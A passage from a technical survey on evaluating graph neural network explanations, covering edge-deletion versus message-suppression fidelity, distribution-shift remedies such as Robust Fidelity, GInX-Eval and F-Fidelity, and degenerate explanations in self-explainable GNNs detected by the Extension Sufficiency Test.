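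The other networks did not. The three classifiers for the molecule dataset Tox21 performed too poorly to be informative, which left 11 pairings of a dataset with GCN or GATv2. The table shows how much better the ranking built with the same intervention as the evaluator did than the mismatched ranking. A negative number means the mismatched ranking did better. The last two columns give the same comparison for GNNExplainer.

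| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients, scored by deletion | Integrated Gradients, scored by suppression | GNNExplainer, scored by deletion | GNNExplainer, scored by suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | 1.38 | −0.32 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | −0.14 | −0.71 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
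| MUTAG, GCN | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

For Integrated Gradients, the gap between the two rankings depended on the evaluator's intervention in 10 of the 11 pairings, in the same direction for all ten seeds. In nine of these pairings, each ranking beat the other under its own intervention. In the tenth, Synth-Dist, an artificial task in which the network predicts how far apart two houses are, the suppression ranking won under both interventions, but by much more when the evaluator also used suppression.

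BA-2Motifs was the exception. The sum of the two leads was 0.43 for two-layer networks and −0.92 for four-layer networks, a difference that can't be seen in the average. BA-2Motifs was also one of three pairings that Di Mauro and colleagues had chosen in advance as their main test. The other two both used BACE, a set of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit an enzyme, and showed the effect clearly.

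The leads are in raw score units, which are hard to interpret, but the paper also reports the results as probabilities. Averaged over both interventions and all removal steps, the matched ranking lowered the predicted class's probability by 2 to 25 percentage points more than the mismatched ranking did. The difference was largest for GCN on Mutagenicity. An evaluator could easily mistake a difference of that size for evidence that one explainer is better than another.

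The effect also depends on which output is measured. When Di Mauro and colleagues measured the predicted class's lead over the other classes instead of its raw score, the effect held in nine pairings instead of ten. When they used probabilities, it held in ten again, but it appeared on BA-2Motifs and disappeared on SPMotif.

### GNNExplainer gives less consistent results

Integrated Gradients suits a controlled comparison because it has no random search. GNNExplainer's results were less consistent. Di Mauro and colleagues first took the rankings from PyTorch Geometric's version, which suppresses messages, and scored each ranking under both suppression and structural deletion. The scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 pairings, with the larger drop under suppression in five and under structural deletion in two. On BA-2Motifs, suppression gave the larger drop in raw score but the smaller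 drop in probability.

They then built a second version of GNNExplainer whose mask acts before the network computes neighbour counts or attention. Each version beat the other under its own intervention in only four of the 11 pairings, and on BA-MultiShapes each lost under its own.

One likely reason is that GNNExplainer's rankings are unstable. The researchers ran it five times per graph from different random starting points, for 100 rounds each, and the rankings for the same graph often had little in common. In a separate pilot, the rankings had not reliably settled even after 1,600 rounds. The results therefore apply to these runs and may not hold for GNNExplainer in general.

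The paper also compares GNNExplainer with SubgraphX, using structural deletion and the same number of edges for both. Removing GNNExplainer's edges changed more predictions in seven of the nine completed pairings, with no clear difference in the other two. SubgraphX's developers found the reverse, with the removal of SubgraphX's explanations lowering the predicted probability far more. The way each study removed edges could partly explain the difference. SubgraphX's search sets the features of absent nodes to zero, which leaves neighbour counts unchanged, whereas this comparison recomputed them. But the studies also used different networks, so we cannot tell how much of the reversal is due to the removal method.

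### One direction or both

An undirected edge carries two messages per layer, one in each direction. Most software therefore stores it as two directed edges, which Di Mauro and colleagues call arcs. An explainer that scores arcs separately can remove the message in one direction and keep the message in the other.

In the three-node network A–B–C, A's final number is 1. Removing only the arc from C to B lowers it to 0, because A receives information about C through B. Removing only the arc from B to C leaves it at 1. So if the network classifies node A, only the C-to-B direction of the edge B–C matters. But a chemist cannot remove just one direction of a bond, and drawings of molecules don't usually show bond directions.

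Di Mauro and colleagues ranked arcs in their main experiment, then repeated it with whole edges, scoring each edge as the sum of its two arcs' scores. Each ranking won under its own intervention in all 11 pairings, compared with nine when they ranked arcs. BA-2Motifs, which had been the exception with arcs, now showed a clear effect.

Other papers handle direction differently. Lucic and colleagues remove both directions together. *Illuminati* (2023), an explainer for cybersecurity, learns a separate mask value for each direction and combines the two with a function the user chooses. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* treats the two directions as separate edges, so each occlusion score measures the effect of removing only one. Edge counts can also be ambiguous. *GInX-Eval* lists an average of 51.9 edges for the blood–brain barrier molecules, about twice the number of bonds,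 so it presumably counts both directions. If an explainer ranks the two directions separately, a "top 10" explanation could contain anywhere from five to ten bonds.

An edge can also be removed from one layer at a time. PyTorch Geometric puts the same mask on every layer (see Debian's copy of *utils.py*), which matches the idea that an edge is either present or absent. GraphMask decides separately for each layer whether to remove an edge. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied it to a question-answering network with three layers, 52% of the messages it kept were in the first layer. The network used two of the four edge types only in that layer, which a single mask for all layers could not have shown.

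### Choosing an intervention

Di Mauro and colleagues do not regard either intervention as the correct one. Structural deletion suits questions about the graph, such as what the network would predict if one paper had not cited another, while suppression suits questions about the computation, such as whether the network used information from that citation. Structural deletion may produce a graph unlike any in the training data, and suppression may produce internal values that never occurred during training.

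They also warn that a larger drop shows only that the output is sensitive to that way of removing those edges, not that the explanation is better. Their evidence is limited to graph classification tasks, and all three GATv2 pairings involved molecules. They recommend that anyone reporting a fidelity score state the intervention, the output measured, the class it refers to, and whether the unit of removal is an arc or a whole edge. If the question doesn't settle which intervention to use, they advise testing both.

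### Keeping only the explanation

The experiment measured only the effect of removing the top-ranked edges, so most of what follows about sufficiency tests, which keep only those edges, is inference. The exception is GIN, where the proof covers every set of removed edges, including all edges outside the top-ranked ones, so a sufficiency test gives the same result under both interventions.

For the other designs, the choice may matter even more in a keep-only test, because the test usually removes most of the graph. If a node averages ten messages, structurally removing one edge changes the coefficients of the other nine from 1/10 to 1/9, while removing all but one changes the remaining edge's coefficient from 1/10 to 1.

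Suppose all ten messages equal 4 and the network outputs "yes" when their average is above 3. The table gives the number of edges in the smallest explanations, where the average of no messages is defined as zero.

| | Structural deletion | Message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set to keep | 1 | 8 |
| Smallest set to remove | 10 | 3 |

Under structural deletion, the node appears to follow an OR rule: any one of the ten edges is enough. Under suppression, it appears to need at least eight of them. The network is the same in both cases, and each description is accurate for its intervention. The hitting-set relationship holds in both cases. Under suppression, for example, a set must contain at least three of the ten edges to overlap every group of eight.

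Suppression also lets edges outside the explanation affect a keep-only test. When we keep only the message of 6 in the first example, the result is 2 because the node still divides by three, a count that includes the two suppressed edges. PyTorch Geometric's fidelity function computes Fid- this way, so a good score on a GCN may depend on neighbour counts that include edges outside the explanation.

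Mixing interventions also breaks the rule that an explanation fails the necessity test exactly when its complement passes the sufficiency test. With the messages 3, 3 and 6 and a threshold of 3, structurally deleting the first two edges leaves the answer at "yes", so they fail the necessity test. By the rule, their complement, the third edge, should be sufficient. But if we test it by suppressing the other two messages, the average is 2 and the answer is "no".

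## Does a changed prediction show that an edge mattered, or only that the edited graph was unfamiliar?

A changed prediction shows that the network responds to the edit, but the reason may be that the edited graph is unlike anything in its training data. Both tests create such out-of-distribution graphs. Suppose the explanation is the two bonds of a nitro group in a molecule with 31 bonds. The sufficiency test deletes the other 29 and leaves most of the atoms unconnected. The necessity test deletes only the two nitro bonds, but this disconnects both oxygen atoms. Neither kind of graph appears in a training set of intact molecules.

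Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) visualized this shift on BA-2Motifs in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, to place each graph on a two-dimensional map. The planted patterns alone and the graphs without them both landed in clearly different regions from the original graphs.

### How unfamiliar graphs mislead both tests

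The same paper gives an example with random graphs, some of which also contain a ring that joins all the nodes in a fixed order. Each graph has 100 nodes and a 50% chance of an edge between any two, which gives about 2,500 edges. The ring, when present, contains 100 of them. The network outputs "yes" if the graph contains the ring and has at least 1,250 edges, and "no" otherwise. Graphs with fewer edges practically never occur, so the minimum has no effect on accuracy.

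Keeping only the ring leaves 100 edges, which changes the network's answer to "no", so the ring fails the sufficiency test. Yet the ring's presence decides the answer for every graph the network is likely to receive. Deleting 1,300 edges outside the ring also changes the answer to "no", so those edges pass the necessity test, even though the network would have given its original answer with almost any other edges in their place.

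Zheng and colleagues also claim that Fid+ minus Fid- is higher for a random half of the edges than for the ring. This seems mistaken. A random half almost never contains the complete ring, so both explanations get a difference of zero. The score is still poor, though, because it doesn't distinguish the right explanation from a random one.

Neither test gives a wrong result here, because the network does output "no" for the ring alone. But it is a mistake to treat that output as evidence about what decided the prediction for the full graph.

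*GInX-Eval* tested a trained network on BA-HouseGrid, a dataset of artificial graphs in which the network must tell planted houses from planted grids. It deleted the edges outside these patterns first, and the network's accuracy still fell. When it fine-tuned the network (continued its training) on graphs with the same deletions, accuracy did not fall, so the remaining edges still contained what the task required.

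The paper also describes a likely false failure on the sufficiency test. In a network trained on mutagenicity data, the vectors for toxic fragments lay closer to those for harmless molecules than to those for toxic ones, and the network classified the fragments as harmless. It may have done so because the fragments were unfamiliar, or because it relied on something other than the annotated structure. The paper acknowledges that the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

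### Robust Fidelity

The simplest remedy is to make smaller edits. The randomised versions of Fid+ and Fid- described earlier come from Zheng and colleagues, who call them Robust Fidelity:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(p(G_i) - \mathbb{E}\big[p(G_i \setminus S_i)\big]\Big), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(p(G_i) - \mathbb{E}\big[p(R_i \cup T_i)\big]\Big)$$

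Here Sᵢ is the set of explanation edges to delete, each chosen with probability α₁. Tᵢ is the set of edges outside the explanation to keep, each chosen with probability α₂, and p is the probability of the correct class. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary scores. Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9 and average over 50 draws. For a molecule with 30 bonds, ten of them in the explanation, each draw then deletes about one bond from the explanation or two from the rest.

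Their theoretical argument assumes that a network becomes less reliable as graphs become less typical. If a graph is d edge changes away from the nearest typical graph, the network agrees with the best possible classifier with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{d+1}\right)^{\delta}$$

With δ = 0.1, this is 93% after one change and 74% after 20. The formula is a modelling assumption, not a measurement of trained networks.

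To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues degraded the planted or annotated pattern in each graph by removing some of its edges and adding others from outside it. An explanation should score worse as it loses more of the pattern. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each score and the number of edges by which the explanation differs from the pattern. The ideal is −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid-.

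| Network and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, Mutagenicity | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
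| GIN, Mutagenicity | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The correlation for each ordinary score had the wrong sign in four of the eight cases, while the correlations for the robust scores were almost perfect in seven. These correlations compare only explanations with the same share of added edges, so they don't measure how well the scores detect irrelevant edges, a known weakness of randomised Fid+.

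The exception is GIN on Tree-Grid, where every score ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this task, but it classified 97% of the test nodes correctly. It may have learned to recognise something other than the complete grid, in which case the scores could be right even though they disagree with the annotation. The comparison assumes that the networks rely on the annotated patterns, which is less safe to assume for Mutagenicity, where both networks had a test accuracy of only about 82%.

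In one case study, Zheng and colleagues compared the annotated explanation of a molecule with another that contained no information about the label:

| Score | Annotated explanation | Uninformative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fid+ (high is good) | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Fid- (low is good) | 0.63 | −0.03 |
| Robust Fid+ (high is good) | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Robust Fid- (low is good) | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The uninformative explanation does better than the annotated one on both tests under the ordinary scores, but worse under the robust scores. Even with the annotated explanation intact, deleting about a tenth of the other bonds lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.30 on average. Either the network also used those bonds, or small edits are enough to make its predictions unreliable.

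The main objection to Robust Fidelity is that its edits are too mild to answer the original question. The table returns to the graph with edges a, b and c, where the network ignores c. It gives the label versions of the scores, which count changed predictions.

| Rule | Explanation | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | {a, b} | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| a AND b | {c} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
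| a OR b | {a, b} | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| a OR b | {c} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Under the OR rule, the irrelevant edge c gets an almost perfect robust Fid- of 0.01, because at least one of a and b survives in 99% of draws. The robust scores still rank the two explanations correctly, but a score of 0.01 does not show that c is sufficient. Robust Fid+ is also low for small explanations, whatever their quality. If an explanation has two edges, 81% of draws delete neither, so its score cannot exceed 0.19.

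Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the size of the edits. If α₁ is 0 and α₂ is 1, every graph stays intact and familiar, but both scores are always zero. Larger edits make the scores more informative until the graphs become too unfamiliar. The right balance is hard to find without annotations. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for robust Fid+ became positive once α₁ exceeded 0.2, so a user who chose 0.3 would have tended to prefer the worse explanations.

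### GInX-Eval

The opposite approach is to keep the large edits and train the network to handle them. *GInX-Eval* does this in five steps:

1. An explainer ranks the edges of every graph in the training and test sets.
2. The researchers delete the top 10% of edges from every graph.
3. They fine-tune the original network on the edited training graphs.
4. They measure its accuracy on the edited test graphs.
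5. They repeat the process with larger deletions, starting from the original network each time.

The score after deleting a share t of the edges is

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{test accuracy after deleting the top } t$$

A high score means that the fine-tuned network could not make up for the lost edges. A companion score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to accuracy lost early:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big]$$

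If accuracy falls by 30 percentage points after the first 10% of edges, this adds 0.30 to EdgeRank. The same fall between 80% and 90% adds only 0.06.

By this measure, several popular explainers did worse than random deletion, including PGExplainer, RCExplainer, occlusion and Integrated Gradients. GNNExplainer was among the better methods. But on every annotated dataset except one, where the task is to detect benzene rings, deleting random edges reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the annotated edges. An explainer that found exactly the right edges might therefore not have beaten random deletion either.

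The networks also predicted well from other information. On the mutagenicity data, accuracy was still 85% after the researchers deleted half of the edges at random and fine-tuned the network, compared with 91% for the original network on intact molecules.

This ability to adapt leads to the main objection, which is that the fine-tuned network differs from the one that made the prediction. If the original network detected mutagens only by their nitro groups, fine-tuning could teach it to use another clue, and the nitro bonds would then appear unimportant. The same objection applied to Kosan and colleagues' retraining experiment.

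The deletions can also reveal a graph's class. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, raise this objection to ROAR, an earlier method that retrains image classifiers in a similar way. For example, an explainer might break a ring in every mutagenic molecule but delete a side bond in every harmless one. The fine-tuned network could then learn that a broken ring means "mutagenic". Accuracy would stay high, so the explainer would get a low score even if it had picked the right bonds.

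*GInX-Eval* defends fine-tuning as necessary to separate the effect of losing informative edges from that of the distribution shift. It proposes the method as a check on other scores and on dataset annotations, rather than for routine use, because each explainer requires about ten rounds of fine-tuning. This use is reasonable because a fine-tuned network's accuracy is evidence about which edges carry information about the label, though it is much weaker evidence about which edges the original network used.

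### F-Fidelity

F-Fidelity, from an overlapping team to the one behind Robust Fidelity, combines fine-tuning with small random edits. It fine-tunes one copy of the network on inputs with random parts missing, without consulting any explainer, so the deletions cannot reveal the label. The same copy then serves for every explainer. If M is a random set of at most a share β of a graph's edges, the training loss for a graph network would be

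$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(G \setminus M),\, Y\big)\big]$$

where Y is the correct label and ℓ measures the prediction error. The evaluation then deletes random parts of the explanation or the complement, but never more than the copy has learned to handle:

$$\text{edges deleted from } R = \min\big(\alpha|R|,\ \beta|G|\big), \qquad \text{edges deleted from } C = \min\big(\alpha|C|,\ \beta|G|\big)$$

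By default, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, so the limit in a graph with 30 edges is three. The score would delete two edges from an explanation of four and three from an explanation of ten. Zheng and colleagues introduced the limit because Robust Fidelity deletes a fixed share of the explanation, which can be a large part of the graph if the explanation is large. Once an explanation is large enough for the limit to apply, adding irrelevant edges makes the deletions less likely to remove relevant ones, as in the fixed-budget score discussed earlier.

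The experiments show how much random deletion alone can reduce a network's accuracy. They use images, sensor readings and text, so they do not show how well the method works on graphs. The table gives the accuracy of three networks after part of the input was randomly masked.

| Data | Network | Nothing masked | 5% masked | 10% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | original | 73.2% | 56.7% | 41.8% |
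| | fine-tuned | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| Boiler sensor readings | original | 82.2% | 68.9% | 57.9% |
| | fine-tuned | 86.4% | 74.0% | 63.9% |
| Sentences (SST2) | original | 82.5% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| | fine-tuned | 82.7% | 80.2% | 79.2% |

On the photographs, masking a random tenth of the pixels lowered the original network's accuracy by 31 percentage points, and fine-tuning removed almost the entire loss. On the sensor readings, accuracy still fell by more than 22 points after fine-tuning. The sentence classifier lost little accuracy even without fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest measuring accuracy under random masking before choosing a score, and using ordinary fidelity if the network loses little accuracy. The same check would be easy to run on a graph network, since it only requires deleting random edges from the test graphs.

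To compare the scores, they added increasing amounts of noise to an explainer's output, assuming that noisier explanations are worse. They then correlated the amount of noise with each method's version of Fid+, so the ideal correlation is again −1. For explanations from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based explainer, on CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. Ordinary fidelity and ROAR thus tended to give noisier explanations higher scores. With LayerCAM, a related explainer, F-Fidelity's correlation was only −0.26, still the best of the four. On most of the other image tests, F-Fidelity and Robust Fidelity both had correlations of −1.

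F-Fidelity also tests a fine-tuned network instead of the original. Zheng and colleagues reply that fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on intact photographs, that the two networks mostly made the same predictions, and that their Grad-CAM heat maps looked similar. The networks agreed less as β rose, so Zheng and colleagues recommend a moderate value such as 0.1.

These replies make large changes less likely, but they do not settle the question. The heat-map argument is somewhat circular, because the score is meant to test whether such heat maps can be trusted. Two networks can also make the same predictions on intact inputs while relying on different parts of them. Random masking rewards a network for using other evidence when part of the input is missing. If a graph network originally relied only on edge a, fine-tuning could teach it to use edge b when a is absent. Deleting a would then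 change the original network's prediction but not the copy's.

Another option is to leave the network unchanged and give unfamiliar graphs less weight. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) describes one such score, OAR, by Fang and colleagues. OAR keeps the explanation fixed, randomly alters the rest of the graph, and measures how well the prediction survives. It then reweights the altered graphs to keep the evaluation close to the original data. If the prediction survives on a familiar graph with a weight of 0.9 and changes on an unfamiliar one with a weight of 0.1, the weighted share of changes is 10% instead of 50%. This avoids testing a different network, but the result depends on how well the weights measure familiarity, and reweighting cannot produce a familiar graph if every altered graph is unfamiliar.

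### Three responses from 2026

Some recent papers rely less on deletion tests, or use them for more limited purposes. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, rely mainly on human annotations to decide which edges are important. They study self-explainable GNNs that, when given their own explanation as input, select different edges the second time. On BA-2Motifs, the scores of annotated edges stayed fairly stable between the two passes, while the scores of some other edges changed a lot. Their method, Self-Denoising, therefore lowers the scores of unstable edges:

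$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

Here m⁽¹⁾ and m⁽²⁾ are an edge's scores in the two passes, and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.90 and then 0.50 gets a corrected score of 0.54. An edge that scores 0.80 and then 0.78 gets 0.78, so it moves ahead of the first edge in the ranking.

Checking an explanation against annotations does not require running the network on an unfamiliar fragment of the graph, so distribution shift cannot distort the result. But agreement with annotations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to how the network made its prediction. Self-Denoising can also produce unfamiliar graphs, because its second pass gives the network a masked graph. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that changing the edge weights may cause a distribution shift, which they limit by restricting η.

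In *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) still use fidelity, but to compare explainers. They report that their method, APEX, has higher fidelity than the alternatives they tested. APEX applies Integrated Gradients to node features, adding up the effects of moving from a baseline to the real values. Because its network uses only polynomial operations, APEX can compute the total exactly from a few points along that path, and four are enough for a network with three polynomial blocks.

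Comparing explainers on the same graphs and network controls for only some of the distribution shift. One explainer might select connected groups of atoms and another scattered bonds, and deleting them would produce different kinds of unusual graph. An explainer could then score better because its deletions produce graphs less like those the network was trained on. Even without that problem, ranking first does not show that an explanation is faithful. The exact calculation removes numerical error, but the points between the baseline and the real input may also be unlike the training data. APEX also requires its own type of network, so it cannot explain an ordinary GNN that is already trained.

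Zhang, Betala and Agarwal make distribution shift part of the test. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) measures whether an explainer's output helps a new network cope with unfamiliar data. They run the explainer on a trained network and then train a new one, with a penalty that discourages it from responding to nodes outside the explanation. They test the new network on graphs unlike its training data, such as molecules in a different weight range, and compare it with a network trained without the penalty:

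$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with guidance} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}} \times 100\%$$

If guidance raises accuracy on the unfamiliar graphs from 60% to 66%, the EGS is 10%. The study trained and evaluated 11,200 models, covering eight explainers and four network designs.

EGS assumes that the real causes of a label should remain predictive when other features of the data change. This may suit a chemist who wants to learn what makes molecules toxic, but it tests whether an explanation fits the data, not whether it fits the network. Suppose the original network relies on a shortcut that works only for light molecules. A faithful explanation would include that shortcut, and guiding a new network towards it would probably make the new network worse on heavy molecules. The explanation would then get a negative score even though it was correct about the original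 network.

Training on graphs with missing edges may be a more direct way to reduce the problem. In the same paper's artificial datasets, half of the graphs contain complete triangles or pentagons. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal made the other half by generating similar graphs and deleting one random edge from each triangle or pentagon. A necessity test that deletes one of these edges should therefore produce a graph that is fairly familiar to a network trained on such data. A keep-only test would still remove everything around the pattern, and the training data contain no examples of that.

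## Can an explanation pass the tests without showing what the model used?

A self-explainable GNN can pass both tests with an explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. The network's extractor processes the whole graph before it selects the subgraph R, so it can compute the answer first and then encode it by selecting any piece of the graph that the classifier has learned to associate with that answer. Azzolin and colleagues identified this failure in 2026 and call such explanations degenerate.

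### A green node that means "red"

In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green node and one violet node with no edges. The correct label is "blue" if the graph has more blue nodes than red, and "red" otherwise. One possible network works like this:

| Graph | Extractor selects | Classifier outputs |
|---|---|---|
| at least as many red nodes as blue | the green node | "red" |
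| more blue nodes than red | the violet node | "blue" |

This network is always right. Every graph contains both the green and the violet node, so their presence cannot distinguish the labels, and the extractor must be comparing the numbers of red and blue nodes. The explanation shows neither of those colours. A user who saw the green node in bold for every "red" prediction would wrongly conclude that green nodes matter. Swapping green and violet throughout would give an equally accurate network with the opposite explanations.

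Training can favour this solution because it rewards small explanations. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for five published designs, a code of this kind achieves the lowest possible training loss. One of the five, SMGNN, adds a penalty of λ/|V| for each selected node, where |V| is the number of nodes in the graph. With λ = 0.4 and 50 nodes, selecting the green node adds 0.008 to the loss, while selecting 20 red nodes adds 0.16. The code makes no prediction errors, so no other non-empty explanation can achieve a lower loss.

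The proof assumes that the extractor gives each node one of two extreme scores and selects at least one node. It shows that a degenerate explanation is among the best solutions, but not that training will find it, since a single red node would be an equally good solution. The result doesn't require a node that appears in every graph. Recurring subgraphs can also serve as codes if every graph contains one for its class and no subgraph stands for two classes.

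### Why the usual tests miss the code

The tests run the whole network again on an edited graph, including the extractor. For a graph labelled "red", with the green node as its explanation, they give these results:

- Keeping only the green node leaves no red nodes and no blue ones. This is a tie, so the prediction is still "red", and the explanation passes the sufficiency test.
- Deleting the green node leaves the extractor without its code. The classifier then gives each label a probability of 50%, which counts as a change, so the explanation also passes the necessity test.
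- Deleting edges has no effect, because the label depends only on the numbers of nodes. Randomised Fid-, which deletes random edges outside the explanation, therefore gives a perfect score.

The violet node does worse on the first test. Keeping only that node also produces a tie, so the prediction changes from "blue" to "red". But it passes any test that only deletes edges.

Necessity tests are generally unsuitable for detecting this failure. The classifier depends on the code, so removing the code disrupts the prediction even if the code reveals little about the extractor's reasoning.

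### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Azzolin and colleagues propose a stricter test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It looks for the largest change in output over all the subgraphs between the explanation and the full graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

The function d measures the difference between two outputs. If d counts only changes of class, R passes when EST is zero. The green node fails because keeping it with one blue node changes the prediction from "red" to "blue".

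Passing the full test is the same as meeting the first condition for a prime implicant explanation, that no combination of restored parts changes the prediction. EST does not check the second condition, that R contains nothing unnecessary. The paper's theorem states that EST rejects the smallest subgraphs that preserve a prediction, but the proof exempts those that are also prime implicant explanations. For example, {a} passes under the rule "a OR b".

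In practice, EST samples 50 of these subgraphs. It always keeps R, then keeps each node outside R with probability one half, and then does the same for each remaining edge outside R. It uses the worst result rather than the average. The sufficiency score in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* also samples subgraphs that contain the explanation, but it measures how consistently they preserve the prediction. If one subgraph in 50 changes the class, averaging gives a score of 98%, while EST rejects the explanation.

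### Rejection rates for known-unfaithful explanations

Azzolin and colleagues built a benchmark to compare the tests, using accurate networks whose explanations were known to be unfaithful. The explanations were green or violet nodes in the red-blue task, background pixels in images of handwritten digits, hydrogen or carbon atoms in the MUTAG molecules, and a comma or full stop in sentences. A good test should reject as many of these explanations as possible. The table gives the range across three self-explainable designs, GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. "Complement swap" replaces everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph with the same label.

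| Test | Red-blue | Digits | MUTAG | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid- | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Fid+ | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Randomised Fid- | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Complement swap | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

On MUTAG, Fid+ accepted at least 95% of the unfaithful explanations. EST was the only test that rejected a large share of them on all four datasets, though it missed about half on the red-blue task.

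Sampling probably caused those misses, since the full test would reject the green node in any graph with at least one blue node. Suppose a graph has 70 red nodes and 30 blue ones. If each of 50 samples contains a random half of the nodes, the chance that any of them has a blue majority is less than one in a thousand. With 55 red nodes and 45 blue ones, at least one sample almost certainly has a blue majority. The sampled test therefore tends to detect the code only when the two colours are nearly balanced. Taking more samples raised EST's rejection rate for GSAT to about 65%, while the other tests levelled off at around 17% or did not improve.

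A test could also do well on this benchmark by rejecting everything. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues used networks whose explanations contained all the relevant information. On the red-blue task, these explanations included every node of the majority colour, which made them sufficient because deleting other nodes cannot change which colour is ahead. EST rejected about 1% of them on the red-blue task and 1–7% on the digits.

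The complement swap rejected 76–93% and 35–86% of them, so its 99% rejection rate on the unfaithful digit explanations is weak evidence that it detects unfaithfulness. On the red-blue task, if the explanation contains a graph's three red nodes, the swap can bring in 20 blue nodes from another "red" graph without that graph's red nodes, which can change the prediction. If the explanation is only the green node, the swap brings in all the red and blue nodes of a graph with the same label, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation passes.

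EST's advantage was smaller for explanations that looked right to people. In another experiment, the digit images had coloured corners that revealed the class, and the explanations showed only the digit and its surroundings. Replacing the corner colours with those of other classes reduced the networks' accuracy from almost 100% to less than 4%, so the networks depended heavily on the colours. EST rejected 51% of SMGNN's explanations and 54% of GSAT's, while Fid- rejected 51% and 45%. Randomised Fid- rejected none of SMGNN's and 16% of GSAT's.

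### False alarms and redundant edges

EST can reject a faithful explanation because the sampled graphs are unlike those the network was trained on. An edge between two nodes outside the explanation has a one-in-eight chance of remaining, since the sample must keep both nodes and then the edge itself. Most samples from a molecule are therefore scattered fragments, and taking the worst of 50 results makes a false rejection more likely. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation.

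They ran the check for false alarms only on the red-blue task and the digits, where they knew which information was sufficient. There is therefore no false-alarm rate to compare with EST's 94–97% rejection rate on MUTAG. If the networks change their predictions on most fragments of molecules, EST would also reject many good explanations on MUTAG.

EST also cannot detect redundant edges or nodes. Adding them to a passing explanation never makes it fail, and even the whole graph passes.

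Even a degenerate explanation can pass the full test. Suppose a network looks for a house-shaped pattern and selects the green node as its explanation when the graph has no house. Deleting parts of this graph cannot create a house, so the network still predicts "no" for every subgraph that contains the green node. The green node therefore passes EST, although the network had to search the whole graph to rule out a house. The empty set is also sufficient here, so the green node is redundant. Azzolin and colleagues leave open whether prime implicant explanations can be degenerate.

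### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also found degenerate explanations when they trained the networks with the networks' usual objectives. The table shows the share of explanations that EST rejected. It omits DIR on two datasets because DIR's accuracy on them was too low.

| Dataset | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-blue | 59.3% | 70.2% | 86.8% |
| Digits | 2.4% | – | 99.5% |
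| MUTAG | 64.5% | – | 75.2% |
| Sentences | 0.0% | 49.5% | 4.3% |

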